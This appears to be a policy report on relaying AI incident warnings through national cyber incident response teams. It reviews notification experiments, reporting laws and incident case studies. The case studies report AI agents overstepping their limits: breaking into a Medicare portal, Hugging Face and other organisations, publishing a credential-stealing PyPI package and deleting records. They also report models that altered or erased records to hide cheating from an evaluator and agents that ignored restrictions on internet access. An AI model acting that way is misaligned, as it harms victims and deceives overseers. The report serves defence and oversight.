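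The Internet Society's objections apply fairly well to a relay for AI incidents, though it wasn't writing about one. A CIRT with five staff would have to keep its contact details current with the UN, FIRST, a regional network and the ITU, and answer test messages from some of them. In a real emergency, it might get four slightly different versions of the same notice, or none because each network assumed another had sent it.

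Some duplication is useful, though, when messages can go astray. Suppose, for illustration, that the UN's contact in a country answers 70% of the time and the ITU's contact does too. If the two fail independently, at least one of them will answer 91% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). The benefit almost disappears if both lists name the same analyst, so a second channel is worth having only if it leads to a different person or office. Putting a shared reference number on every copy of a notice would also help the recipient see that the messages concern the same incident.

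The worry about the mandate is harder to answer. A relay would handle sensitive information about companies and governments, and its operator would have to choose which states to warn. Rival states would try to influence those choices. Limiting the ITU to passing on notices without judging them would help, but deciding who is affected takes some judgement. Companies might also hesitate to send details of a security flaw to an organisation that all governments own.

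So duplication is a strong objection to creating a second global contact list, but quite a weak one to the ITU filling gaps in the first. UNODA could keep maintaining the UN directory, while BDT helped states without a contact to name one, trained that person and had its regional offices follow up when nobody replied. The Internet Society might well accept this as technical assistance. It would also fit Resolution 130's instruction to work with other UN bodies without duplicating their work.

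The ITU would be well placed for this job. In May 2024, 101 UN members had yet to nominate anyone to the directory. Only 22 of the 194 countries in the ITU's index lacked a focal point for the 2024 edition, so at least three-quarters of those 101 had one. BDT could start by writing to these focal points and asking who in their government takes calls at night.

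## How well do warnings sent through national CIRTs reach those who can act?

National CIRTs usually answer a warning from abroad, but perhaps only half of them pass it on. The evidence comes from two main experiments in early 2016 and a later one in 2020–21. They tested warnings about ordinary security flaws, so they are only a rough guide to how teams would treat an AI incident notice today.

### Writing to operators directly or through a CIRT

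In January 2016, Li, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for equipment with security problems (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). They found about 46,000 industrial control systems (computers that run machinery or buildings) that anyone could reach online, 181,000 servers and routers with a gap in their firewalls, and 84,000 machines that attackers had used to flood other networks with traffic. They then looked up who was responsible in WHOIS, the public register of internet addresses, and got about 12,000 contacts.

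Li and colleagues divided the contacts at random. They emailed some directly. For others, they wrote to the national CIRT of the country where the equipment was, or asked US-CERT, the American national team, to inform its counterparts. A control group got no notice until the study was over. The researchers had to warn everyone about the firewall gaps, so for those they used the repair rate in the weeks before the notices as the comparison. Daily scans showed which contacts had fixed at least one machine.

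Two days after the notices went out, 9.8% of the contacts who got a detailed email had closed a firewall gap, compared with 3.1% where the notice went to the national CIRT and 1.4% where it went to US-CERT. For industrial control systems, the figures were 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%. After two weeks, detailed emails had raised the repair rate to 2.4 times that of the comparison group for firewalls and three times for control systems. Even with the best method, no more than 18% of contacts fixed anything. No route had a measurable effect on the machines used for flooding attacks, whose owners had probably ignored earlier warnings too.

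The US-CERT route most closely resembles a relay with a central sender, and it did no better than sending no warnings. Li and colleagues suspected that US-CERT had passed nothing on, and one national team told them it had received no notice from US-CERT. But US-CERT had only a request from researchers, and a sender with a formal mandate might do better.

Some national teams warned their operators, while others seem to have ignored the notices, but most countries had too few contacts to rank the teams fairly. The comparison also left out equipment in countries without a CIRT. For the flooding machines, that meant 63 countries, many of them African, Central American or small island states. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the states that would need a relay most.

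### Most teams replied, but many may have stopped there

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, ran a similar experiment in the same month with 44,790 flawed websites. Almost all used old versions of WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, and an update would fix their flaws. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws that their owners probably didn't know about.

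The researchers split the sites at random into five equal groups and left one group without a notice. For the group that tested intermediaries, they wrote to 20 national CIRTs, FIRST, and Ops-T, a closed community of security professionals. They sent reminders after two and four weeks. The table shows the share of sites that were no longer vulnerable after about a month.

| Who got the notice | WordPress sites | Sites with previously unknown flaws |
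|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses, such as info@ or security@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The domain's registered contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| National CIRTs, FIRST and Ops-T | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Many WordPress owners install updates without being notified, so the notices raised the repair rate by only two or three percentage points. They made a much bigger difference for the unknown flaws, where the sites notified through intermediaries had the highest repair rate. This looks better for CIRTs than the results of Li and colleagues, but only 31 sites in the intermediary group were fixed, and Ops-T deserves much of the credit. Each notice linked to a full report on the flaw, and Ops-T accounted for 36 of the 70 sites in that group whose reports anyone opened.

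Of the 20 national CIRTs, 18 reacted to the email, but ten of those 18 didn't open any of the linked reports. They may have forwarded the links unread to website owners who then ignored them. Stock and colleagues think it more likely that these teams forwarded nothing, because a team would normally check a stranger's claims before passing them on.

Germany's team seemed more willing to help, probably because the researchers were at a German university and had dealt with the team before. Another team forwarded warnings on Mondays, but the researchers sent theirs on Thursdays, so each notice waited four days. That delay is reasonable for an old WordPress flaw but would use up most of the time available in an AI incident like the one in July 2026.

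### When the CIRT itself sends the warning

Operators might take a warning more seriously if it came from their own national team. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022) tested this with 2,320 operators in 118 countries in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*. These operators' networks let out traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to hide where a flood of traffic comes from.

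In Brazil, the researchers worked with NIC.br, a trusted body with a role like a national CIRT's. It agreed to write to 125 operators in Portuguese from its official address. In other countries, the researchers asked national CIRTs to forward notices to 576 operators. They also tried private emails and public mailing lists, and tracked the results from October 2020 to February 2021.

Neither NIC.br's notices nor those sent through other CIRTs did better than no notice. Across private emails and CIRTs combined, 32% of operators who got the plain version of the notice fixed the problem, the same share as in the control group. Only Brazil's public mailing list showed a hint of success, but Lone and colleagues thought it could easily be chance, given how many methods they had tried.

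The result in Brazil is better explained by the difficulty of the repair and by operators already knowing about the problem. A failure to forward the notices is a less likely explanation, since NIC.br had promised to send them. Of the 32 operators who answered a survey, 90% already knew about the problem, and those who had not fixed it mostly said they lacked the time or the technical knowledge. Few operators answered, but their replies suggest that the trial mainly measured willingness to do a difficult repair. By contrast, the port authority would learn something new from a notice about stolen logins, and could easily cancel them.

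Lone and colleagues also mention a much more successful earlier campaign. Kührer and others used national CIRTs and several other channels to warn about time servers that attackers could misuse, and 92% of the servers were fixed. Kührer and others did not compare the channels, so we can't tell how much the CIRTs contributed. News coverage of the attacks may also have persuaded operators to act.

### A relay that already runs every day

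The Shadowserver Foundation's free reports are the best working example of a relay to national CIRTs. According to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, the foundation scans the whole IPv4 internet every day for exposed servers and security flaws. In 2022 it also began scanning addresses in IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems.

According to slides by the Shadowserver Foundation, the reports go to 201 national teams from 135 countries, which together cover 175 countries and territories. This coverage is very good, and the number of teams has nearly doubled since 2019.

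The reports are tables (CSV files) that list internet addresses, the problem found at each one and when it was observed. Even a small team could handle thousands of entries by writing a script that sorts the addresses by network and emails each network's operator.

It isn't publicly known how many teams forward the reports. NCSC Ireland names Shadowserver as a source of its information, so at least one team uses the data, but other teams could be receiving the reports without reading them. The foundation may be able to find out whether teams forward the reports, because it scans the same addresses every day. If flaws disappeared faster in one country than in similar countries after a new type of report began, the team there would probably be passing the reports on.

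A sender of AI incident notices could ask to use the same contacts, but a team's script may collect everything that arrives at those addresses, and a notice in ordinary prose could go unread. The sender would need a separate address or phone number that reaches a person.

### Where messages stop

Some messages fail because the address is dead or missing. In the experiment by Stock and colleagues, for half of the WordPress sites, every email to the standard addresses bounced, and the domain register had no email address for 19% of another group. None of the 20 national CIRTs' addresses bounced. Lone and colleagues dropped only 72 of 2,563 operators as unreachable, after checking a directory that operators keep up to date and trying other addresses. Maintaining a contact list can therefore prevent most of these failures, at least for a few thousand recipients. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*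 (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts at scale as a challenge.

Between 86% and 93% of the contacts that Li and colleagues wrote to never replied, depending on the type of flaw. Of the 685 emails they got back, 530 were automatic replies, 62 were bounces and only 93 came from a person. A relay that counted automatic replies as acknowledgements would greatly overestimate how many people it had reached.

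Repeat notices had different results in the two 2016 experiments. Li and colleagues sent a second notice after a month and saw no effect, while Stock and colleagues saw more people open reports after each reminder. In both experiments, most people who acted did so within days, which is a reason to follow up quickly.

Even a CIRT that wants to help may not know who runs a particular system. Public registers often name the internet provider that holds an address rather than the customer using it. Li and colleagues had five contacts for exposed equipment of a kind used in power grids, but all five were internet providers. Ten days after the detailed notices went out, none of that equipment had been fixed. A national CIRT could do better by asking power companies and ports for their address ranges in advance.

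Recipients also rarely have a duty to act. In the study by Stock and colleagues, the five hosting companies with the most flawed sites were responsible for 2,082 of them, and none of the five companies opened a report. Compulsion seems to work better. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied internet providers that quarantined customers until they fixed their vulnerable devices. According to Lone and colleagues, about 87% fixed them, although they could easily have ended the quarantine themselves. Many CIRTs can't cut anyone off, but they could ask internet providers to do it.

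Other notices fail because recipients distrust them. *Make notifications great again* lists several ways a warning can fail after it arrives: the recipient may distrust, overlook, ignore or misunderstand it. In another study, researchers interviewed 42 website owners who hadn't fixed a reported problem, and many said they had missed the message or taken it for spam. Mail filters can also mistake warnings for spam, and they rejected the notices for 562 of the websites that Stock and colleagues tried to warn about. One hosting company threatened to sue the researchers' university.

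Translation can increase distrust. Li and colleagues translated some notices into German and Dutch, and these led to fewer repairs than the English ones. Several recipients thought a message in their own language from an American university must be a scam. This is poor evidence for sending English notices to French-speaking Africa, since Germans and the Dutch often read English well. But the result suggests that the national CIRT should send the translated version, because people expect it to write in their language.

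### How many states would a notice reach?

These losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 low-capacity states have a team and 80% of those teams have valid contact details. If 60% of the teams with valid details acknowledge a notice within a day, and half of those pass it on, the notice gets past the national team in about 17 of the 100 states. The table compares these made-up rates with the nearest measured ones.

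| Step | Illustrative rate | States left | Nearest measured rate | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state has a team | 70% | 70 | 46% of low-income countries in 2024 | 46 |
| Its contact details work | 80% | 56 | 75% (12 of 16 surveyed teams had reliable phone and email) | 35 |
| The team acknowledges | 60% | 34 | 90% (18 of 20 teams reacted, with no deadline) | 31 |
| It passes the notice on | 50% | 17 | 44% (8 of those 18 teams opened a report) | 14 |

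The two totals are close partly by luck. The measured rates come from different groups of countries, and the third is probably too high because the 20 teams had weeks to reply and were in the countries that hosted the most flawed websites, few of which are likely to be low-capacity states. No experiment has measured how many teams answer within a day. If only 60% did, the measured total would fall from 14 states to about nine. Opening a report is also only a stand-in for passing it on.

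With the illustrative rates, improving the last step would help most. If every team that acknowledged a notice also passed it on, the total would double to 34 states. It would rise to 28 if every team that received a notice acknowledged it, to 24 if every state had a team, and to only 21 if all contact details were correct.

At the measured rates, perfecting the last step would bring the total to 31 states, and giving every state a team would bring it to 30. Improving the last step still looks more worthwhile, because a new team takes years to build, while an existing one could agree on a list of recipients with other parts of government in a few months. In states without a team, another official contact could take the team's place at the first step.

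Recipients may not act even when the notice is passed on to them. In the experiment by Stock and colleagues, when someone opened the report, the flaw was fixed about 40% of the time. At that rate, recipients would act in about seven of the 17 states, or six of the 14, even if all of them read the notice.

### What differs for an AI incident notice

The researchers sent thousands of emails about routine flaws, mostly to strangers. AI incident notices would probably be much rarer, so the sender could phone every team that didn't reply, and recipients would be less likely to get tired of them. But staff would get little practice, and contact details would go out of date without anyone noticing until an emergency. When reports go out daily, the sender learns of a dead address by the next morning because the email bounces.

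A more serious warning should also get a better response. Stock and colleagues note that notices about Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed data on secure websites in 2014, increased the number of patched servers by about 50%. But delays do more harm when a threat is urgent. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, repairs in the national CIRT group didn't speed up until two days after the notice, and an intruder could do a lot of damage in that time.

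The biggest difference may be that some AI incident notices contain no technical data. With an internet address, a CIRT can identify the network that has a problem and check the claim before contacting anyone. A notice that a chatbot has helped someone plan a biological attack has no such address. The CIRT would have to trust the sender and work out who should know, and teams in these experiments seem to have given up at those steps.

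Researchers could also scan a server again to see whether the owner had fixed it. The operator of a relay would have to ask a health ministry whether it had warned its laboratories, and in most cases could not check the answer.

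## Who would send AI incident notices into the network?

The developer is usually the first to learn of a serious AI incident, but no reporting law seems to require it to warn a low-capacity country. Existing laws require reports to the European Commission or to American state governments. In the two best-documented cases of 2026, most of the delay also came before there was a notice to relay.

### Who must tell whom

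The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for this reporting. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report.

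California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report these incidents.

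New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, defines these incidents in the same way. When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office said the reporting deadline was 72 hours.

The American definition is narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may need to investigate for weeks to find out whether it has to report.

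None of these laws names a national AI safety institute as the recipient. An institute learns of an incident through its own testing or from a voluntary report.

Axios reported that the United States announced an AI incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between the two presidents. Neither government seems to have published what would trigger a message or how quickly it would have to be sent.

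| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can information go to a third country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a powerful general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Yes, but confidential details need an agreement |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | The law doesn't list foreign governments |
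| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State government | Unclear |
| National AI institutes | No general duty to tell them | None | The institute | No general rule |
| US–China channel | Not public | Not public | The two governments | No sign of it |

### Does any route reach a low-capacity state?

The EU route comes closest. Article 78, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. A low-capacity state would need a suitable regulator and time to negotiate, and would have to convince the EU that it could protect confidential information. The article also doesn't affect existing rights to issue warnings across borders. The Commission could perhaps send a short warning without confidential details,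 but the article doesn't require it to.

California authorities may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. A report about a port in the Pacific could therefore go to Washington, where somebody would have to decide whether to forward it. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to share selected information with "close allies", which would still leave out most low-capacity states.

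In practice, such a state would learn of an incident from the news or from an email the developer chose to send. OpenAI has started to make its disclosures more regular. In September it announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

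News reports at the time said that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. A relay's central sender could ask OpenAI to notify it whenever an incident affects systems abroad. This would need no new law, but OpenAI could stop at any time, and other developers might not agree to do the same.

### The Medicare portal

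In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Dates below are in Australian time.

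| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and the government doesn't notice | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
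| 14 September | Staff start to verify the claim | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

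(KBIA dates the breach to 18 July, apparently a slip for 18 June, the date in the United States.)

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI's email came on day 83. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and it then took another 29 days to send the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly about this delay, but he also called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable.

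A relay could have helped only with the last five days. ASD's cyber security centre is Australia's national CIRT, and a notice to its duty desk would have avoided the wait in a public inbox. Services Australia would still have had to check the claim, which took two working days. If it had started checking on Thursday morning instead of the following Monday, the portal could have gone offline on Friday evening, four days earlier.

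The saving might be much greater in a low-capacity state, where a small ministry might never open an email sent to its general address. Services Australia, by contrast, checks its inbox daily, has a 24-hour security centre and could call on specialists to test the flaw.

A better label might also have helped. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one. They rated the impact as low, which was reasonable because the data wasn't very sensitive. But nobody seems to have thought of the AI Safety Institute until an adviser in the minister's office asked about it on 19 September. A notice with "AI incident" in its subject line could have prompted that question on the first day.

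Reporting deadlines would have made more difference than a relay, if they had applied. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, counted from 12 August, would have fallen on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August. However, this breach probably did too little harm to count under either law, and neither would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A deadline that starts when the company finds out would also not have shortened the first 54 days.

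### The attack on Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, the attacker's developer and the victim investigated for days without realising they were looking into the same incident. This timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cyber test, and staff decide not to stop the test | |
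| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break in, and staff detect and stop them |
| 16 July | | The company announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data | |
| 19 July | A third alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | |
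| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen logins it has found | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's enquiry as a customer to 16 July, but the accounts otherwise agree that the replaced logins showed the companies they were probably looking at one incident.

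OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found the link, so a relay from developer to victim would have saved no time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the start of the attack. The best opportunity came earlier, inside OpenAI, which had two weeks between the first alert in the table and the attack. Before that alert, in late May, an internal team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

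A relay might have helped in the other direction, from victim to developer. During its investigation, Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server. If it had sent that name to the security teams of the main AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised the server and stopped the agents, which were still attacking its internal systems, three or four days sooner. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name, so the time saved could have been shorter. Still, a relay should accept notices from victims and deliver them to developers, which the simple chain from developer to CIRT doesn't allow.

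It could also have helped OpenAI reach the less prominent victims. In its public updates, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services during the attack. On 28 July, OpenAI was still notifying service owners. A national CIRT could help find the right person at a small company abroad.

Official reporting played almost no part. On 10 August, before the main technical findings came out, a California official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 26 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had sometimes tried to alter or erase records to hide their cheating from the evaluator. This strengthens the case that the models deceived their developer, though the law would still require a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the state had received a basic report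 in July, it could have made its own inquiries about deception.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that other incidents that summer didn't trigger the law either. Mission Local also mentions an attack in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of that attack from Reuters.

### Why originators hold back

Developers have some good reasons to wait, and a relay would have to deal with each of them.

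A report on how a model got out of a test might reveal commercial secrets, such as how the company trains and tests its models. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing such information and giving it to regulators in confidence. That distinction gets weaker as the number of recipients grows, because a secret shared with 190 governments will probably leak. But a port authority only needs to know which logins to cancel, and the developer can tell it that without revealing commercial secrets.

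Australia's inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack. A company's lawyers may therefore want to approve every word of a notice before it goes out. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't bind prosecutors elsewhere. Governments that join a relay could agree not to use a notice as evidence against the company that sent it, though they could still investigate the incident by other means.

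Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A legal duty would remove some of that disadvantage, because all developers would have to report.

**Unfinished investigations.** Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company's announcement, saying it was still investigating. Early accounts often contain mistakes. Hugging Face first reported limited access to internal data, then published a much fuller account on 27 July and corrected part of it on 30 July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach thinks Hugging Face was right to claim only what it knew in its first notice.

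An originator can do the same by sending a short notice at once and the details later. Under the EU code, signatories send an initial report that records what they don't yet know, update it at least every four weeks, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Arnold and Llerena would similarly accept a simple first notice where a full report would interfere with the repair. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email gave only a few facts about the flaw and what the agent had done. OpenAI had probably established most of them well before 10 September.

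To avoid helping attackers, an originator can limit who gets the details of an unfixed flaw, and can also hold them back for a while. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the day after the alert of 5 July, and told the public only later. In a relay, recipients could get a warning and a temporary fix first, then the technical explanation once a repair was available. This wouldn't be safe for every flaw, since a skilled attacker may work out the details from the temporary fix.

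Recipients also have reasons for secrecy. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Few governments would want a relay to tell every other country about a security flaw in their health portal, so any general warning should not name the affected country.

### Rules for sharing a notice

CIRTs already use a convention for confidential messages, the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The author labels each message with a colour:

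- RED is for the individual recipients only.
- AMBER allows recipients to tell people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's professional community, but not in public.
- CLEAR has no limits.

A notice marked AMBER would work in the port case, because FIRST counts a national team's constituents among its clients. If a cautious developer marked everything RED, the CIRT couldn't tell the port authority. For a biological threat, the originator should also name the health ministry and the police as permitted recipients, so that analysts don't have to decide whether they count as clients. The Traffic Light Protocol isn't law, so a government that ignored it would lose only trust and perhaps future notices.

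Notices could also be anonymous. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their incident reports, which suits research on trends better than urgent warnings. In a relay, the central sender could know the originator but replace its name with a reference number. The port authority could cancel its logins without knowing which company's agent had stolen them. Anonymity would be a bigger problem in the biological case, because the police would soon need the company's records of who had been talking to the chatbot.

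### What a notice would have to contain

In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover the date and a description, the harm and who suffered it, the economic sector, and details of the data, the model and its task. In draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to align with this framework wherever possible. If other governments did the same, a developer could reuse most of one report for all of them.

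The OECD designed the framework mainly so that governments could compare incidents and learn from them. An analyst who gets a notice at night needs less information, but also needs to know whom to phone and what to do first. For the port case, a notice could look like this:

| Part of the notice | Example | When the originator must supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and version | Notice 14, version 1, with the time sent | At once |
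| Contact | Name and number of someone at the developer who answers day and night | At once |
| What happened | An AI agent copied logins belonging to a software supplier's customers on Monday | At once |
| Who may be affected | The port authority, with the account names in a separate encrypted message | At once |
| What to do | Cancel the logins today and check for any use since Monday | At once |
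| How certain it is | Theft confirmed, any use of the logins unknown | At once |
| Who may see it | AMBER, including the port authority | At once |
| The model's role | Internal test model, now switched off | Within days |
| Harm so far | None known | Within days, then updated |
| Cause and technical details | How the agent got into the supplier's systems | After the supplier has fixed the flaw |

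The initial report under the EU code is already supposed to cover much of this, including what the company recommends that the authorities do, but it doesn't have to include a phone number that someone answers at night.

The line on certainty matters because each team that relays a notice tends to drop qualifications. If the developer writes that it *suspects* a theft, the port's head of IT should still see "suspects" two steps later. The central sender should therefore forward the original text with any summary or translation.

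### Who could vouch for it?

A recipient needs to know whether a notice comes from the developer and whether its contents are true. The central sender can confirm the source by checking a digital signature or by calling the developer on a number it already has. This takes minutes, and the sender should do it before passing on any notice.

Checking a notice's contents takes longer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour in the attack, which two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published on 26 August. That was 37 days after OpenAI had notified Hugging Face. The two organisations had agreed with OpenAI to cover only a short period (18 days according to Mission Local, a week according to Fortune) and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled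 the incident. A review like this is useful for learning lessons, but it takes too long to complete before sending an urgent notice.

For many cyber incidents, the recipient can check the facts faster than any outsider. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal within two working days, and Hugging Face matched OpenAI's list of stolen logins with its own on the day it was asked. The central sender could forward such notices as soon as it has confirmed who wrote them, and mark them "not independently checked". If the notice is wrong, the port authority will have spent an hour cancelling logins unnecessarily.

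The recipient of a notice about a biological threat can't check it in this way, and a false alarm could lead to a wrongful arrest. Before sending such a notice, the developer should get a second opinion from an institution with the expertise and security clearances, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or an agency of its own government. If the danger seems immediate, the developer should send the notice first and get the second opinion afterward.

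## What could a CIRT do with an AI incident notice?

A national CIRT could do most with a notice about a break-in or a malicious software package, as long as the notice includes something the CIRT's staff can search for. It could do little about a biological threat except find the right official quickly, and it could not switch off a foreign company's model.

### A CIRT's powers

CIRTs mostly work by asking others to act. Their staff can search the logs they have access to, usually those of government networks they monitor, and can scan local internet addresses for a known weakness if the law allows it. They can advise a hospital to disconnect a server, but the hospital normally decides. Internet providers decide whether to block an address across the country, unless a regulator has the power to order it. In most countries only the police, often with a court's approval, can seize a computer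 or demand a customer's name.

A team inside the telecoms regulator, like Egypt's, can therefore probably get an internet provider to act faster than other teams can.

These powers don't depend on whether an AI system caused the incident. A CIRT that is allowed to respond to stolen passwords can also do so when an AI agent stole them. But the CIRT has no authority over the model. Only the developer, or whoever else runs the model, can suspend an account, shut the model down or look up what it did.

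For five kinds of notice, the work would divide roughly like this:

| Notice | What the CIRT can do itself | What it needs in the notice | Whom it must call | What nobody in a low-capacity state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent is breaking into networks | Search logs, help isolate machines, look for the same weakness elsewhere | Addresses, times, accounts used, what the agent copied or changed | The victim, internet providers, the developer | Stop the agent at its source |
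| A software package is malicious, or an AI tool has a flaw | Search for the software and tell users to remove or update it | Exact name and versions, file signatures, addresses, any temporary fix | Software staff in government, banks, telecoms companies and universities | Withdraw the software worldwide |
| Someone is using AI for fraud or impersonation | Warn the public, report fake sites and accounts | Sample messages, account names, web addresses, phone and bank account numbers | Police, banks, phone companies, online platforms | Force a foreign platform to act |
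| A model can help make biological weapons | Confirm the sender and pass the notice on securely | What help the model gave, whether anyone has used it, who may see the notice | Health ministry, police, crisis office | Test or withdraw the model |
| A developer has lost control of a model | Search for its traffic or copies, help disconnect machines | Addresses, file signatures, accounts, what to do with a copy | Hosting companies, internet providers, crisis office, the developer | Stop copies running abroad |

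### An AI agent breaks into networks

A break-in by an AI agent can look like any other to the victim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. The models got in through weak passwords, pages that required no login and other well-known weaknesses. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into.

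A CIRT could handle a case like this much as it handles any intrusion. Staff could use the agent's addresses and the times of the attack to search logs for other victims, and use a description of the weakness to look for others who had it. The developer can also give the victim a record of the commands the agent ran, which a human intruder never would, so the victim doesn't have to work out from scattered traces what the agent took.

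The facts may still change. In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) reported that one model had deleted records, which the July post hadn't mentioned. Anthropic may have told the victim privately, but a victim who knew only about stolen data might change its passwords and never check its database for missing records.

A CIRT could also help the developer reach the victim, since a national team would often know whom to phone. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the break-in, and three days later it was still trying to reach the third. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected, including those hit by a fourth incident, which happened in January but wasn't found until August.

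A CIRT can get an address blocked, but this may not stop the agent, which could return from another one. Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a warning to arrive during the attack, but the company found all the incidents in later reviews.

### A malicious package or a flawed AI tool

One of the three July incidents involved PyPI, the public registry where most programmers get Python software. Anthropic's model found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious one under that name. The package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used logins it stole there to get further into that company.

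The information a CIRT needed was public within hours. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws and malicious packages, dates from Saturday 18 July, 12 days before Anthropic's disclosure. It lists the package's three versions and its name, mlflow-ui, which resembles that of MLflow, a genuine machine-learning tool. The package collected passwords and access keys, sent them to pages on webhook.site, and then downloaded a second program. The entry now also lists those pages and several file signatures, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that let staff recognise identical copies.

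With these details a CIRT could have searched government computers in three ways, each with a catch:

- **By package name.** The search has to be exact. The genuine MLflow had 778,243 downloads that day, according to Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, against 19 for the malicious package.
- **By file signature.** OSV gives a signature for the complete archive of only one of the three versions. It also gives signatures for two of the files inside, which could catch the others if those files hadn't changed.
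- **By web address.** Programmers use webhook.site for ordinary tests. Because the connection was encrypted, a network log would usually show the site but not the page, so innocent users would turn up too.

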